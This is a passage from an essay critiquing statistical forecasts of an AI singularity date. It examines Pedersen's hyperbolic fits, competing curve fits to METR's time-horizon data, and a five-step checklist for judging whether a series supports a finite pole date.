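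Pedersen fitted each series separately and kept one only if a finite date fitted it better than earlier or later dates did. Only the paper count passed, and its fitted curve goes to infinity in 2034.

In several ways this analysis is better than many published forecasts. He saw that the joint fit had merely returned the edge of his search range, and he reported an interval around his final date. He also repeated the calculation without each series in turn. Leaving out the papers moved the date back to the edge of the range, and leaving out any other series did not change it. After a reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, he corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. As Pedersen pointed out, this only confirmed that MMLU had no influence on the date, so it is not a sign of robustness.

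The main problem is that Pedersen tested the hyperbola only against a straight line. Any series that bends upwards will pass such a test. For example, an exponential with a doubling time of one year can produce the numbers 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. The curve 12/(4 − t) − 2 also passes through all three points exactly, and it has a pole in year 4. The peak in Pedersen's fit therefore shows that the number of papers accelerated, but an exponential would have produced a peak too.

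Pedersen also chose the series for its curvature, and his rule counted only series that gave a date. If four series actually follow straight lines with random errors, each has about a 50 percent chance of bending slightly upwards, so the probability that at least one gives a date is about 94 percent. (The fifth, Copilot, has only two data points, which a hyperbola can always fit.) Pedersen describes the peak for papers as unambiguous, so it may not be due to chance, but his rule does little to prevent a chance result.

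Pedersen also used different scales. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, because one very cheap model would have dominated the other values, but left the paper count as it was. If prices fall by a constant percentage each year, the logarithm of tokens per dollar rises in a straight line and can't give a date, whereas a paper count that grew at a constant percentage rate would give one. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so they can't have a pole. His conclusion that machines improve steadily while human excitement accelerates therefore depends partly on how he measured each.

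The same record of releases can have a pole when expressed as a rate but not when expressed as the gap between releases. If the gap shrinks in a straight line, it reaches zero on some date, and the number of releases per year becomes infinite on that date.

Rescaling each series to run from 0 to 1 is harmless when fitting a single series, because k and c adjust to compensate. In a joint fit, it changes how much weight each series gets. One extreme value squeezes the other values in its series into a narrow range, so their errors become small and have little effect on the fit.

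There were also very few data points. Even a dozen points only loosely constrain a curve with three adjustable parameters. Pedersen's paper count covers the previous 12 months, so if he sampled it more than once a year, neighbouring points include many of the same papers. This overlap would make the series smoother than one built from non-overlapping totals, so an ordinary interval around the date would be too narrow.

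### Three futures from METR's data

METR's time horizons come from a much more careful measurement than Pedersen's series, and people have still drawn incompatible conclusions from them. METR itself fits an exponential. A post called *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, written soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, fitted the horizon to a constant divided by (T − t)^q instead. The pole depended on the exponent q:

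| q | Pole |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The fit kept improving as q rose, so the data didn't determine the value of q. The post's author ruled out values above 3 on other grounds, including an analogy with physics. The first two dates have passed, and AI systems still can't do arbitrarily long tasks.

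The post also reported that the hyperbola fitted better than an exponential, but a reader found that the comparison was unfair. The author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the two curves' errors on the horizons. Those errors come mostly from the few largest values, which a fit to logarithms doesn't favour. When the reader fitted both curves in the same way, the exponential had the smaller total error, at 0.107 compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author accepted the correction and added it to the top of the post.

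A similar comparison has supported the opposite conclusion. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading systems and put its inflexion point at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted their curve to the horizons, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves on the same data used to fit them. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast.

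Later data count against their curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflexion point, so their curve limits the horizon to twice its fitted level for June 2025. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to METR figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that pace, it would have risen nearly sixfold between June 2025 and May 2026, the date of the last point on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the data to that point in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and don't dispute that the growth was exponential.

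Nguyen and Fithian question the scale. They used results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises fairly steadily each time the length is multiplied by the same factor. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon could grow quickly for a while just because systems were passing through the range where difficulty hardly rises. As in Ord's analysis, such a change of scale can affect whether progress seems to accelerate without creating a pole.

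### A checklist

Before publishing a date, a forecaster should take these five steps:

1. Fix the measure before looking at the date. Write down the series, the starting year, and whether to use a logarithm. Sandberg warns that people who believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one. Pedersen chose the hyperbola because it reaches infinity at a finite date, so the choice of curve already assumed that there was a date to find.

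2. Compare rival curves. These should include an exponential, an S-curve and a curve that accelerates without a pole, as well as a hyperbola. Fit them all by the same method, measure their errors on the same scale, and allow for the advantage that extra adjustable numbers give. If a curve without a pole does about as well as the hyperbola, the series doesn't support a date.

3. Hold back recent data. Fit the curves to the earlier part of the record and see which best predicts the rest. The held-back points must be the latest ones, because predicting points from the middle of a series tests only how well a curve fills gaps. Von Foerster's population curve failed this kind of test decades before its pole. Refitting to all the data can conceal such a failure. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used figures up to 2023 and still got a pole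 in 2030 for the hyperbolic growth that began around 1700, although that growth has ended.

4. Drop one series at a time. With a single series, drop or alter individual points, starting with the latest. In the example of 1, 2 and 4, lowering the last value to 3.5 moves the pole from year 4 to year 6, and lowering it to 3 removes the pole altogether.

5. Report an interval, and say whether it includes "never". The interval should cover different starting years and different curves as well as random error. METR's 95 percent interval for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days for 2019 to 2025, but 107 to 161 days since 2023, so neither range conveys the full uncertainty. Intervals for a pole are also lopsided. If growth is 3 percent a year, give or take one point, a simple hyperbola has its pole in 33 years, with a range from 25 to 50. If an exponential fits equally well, the range has no upper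 end.
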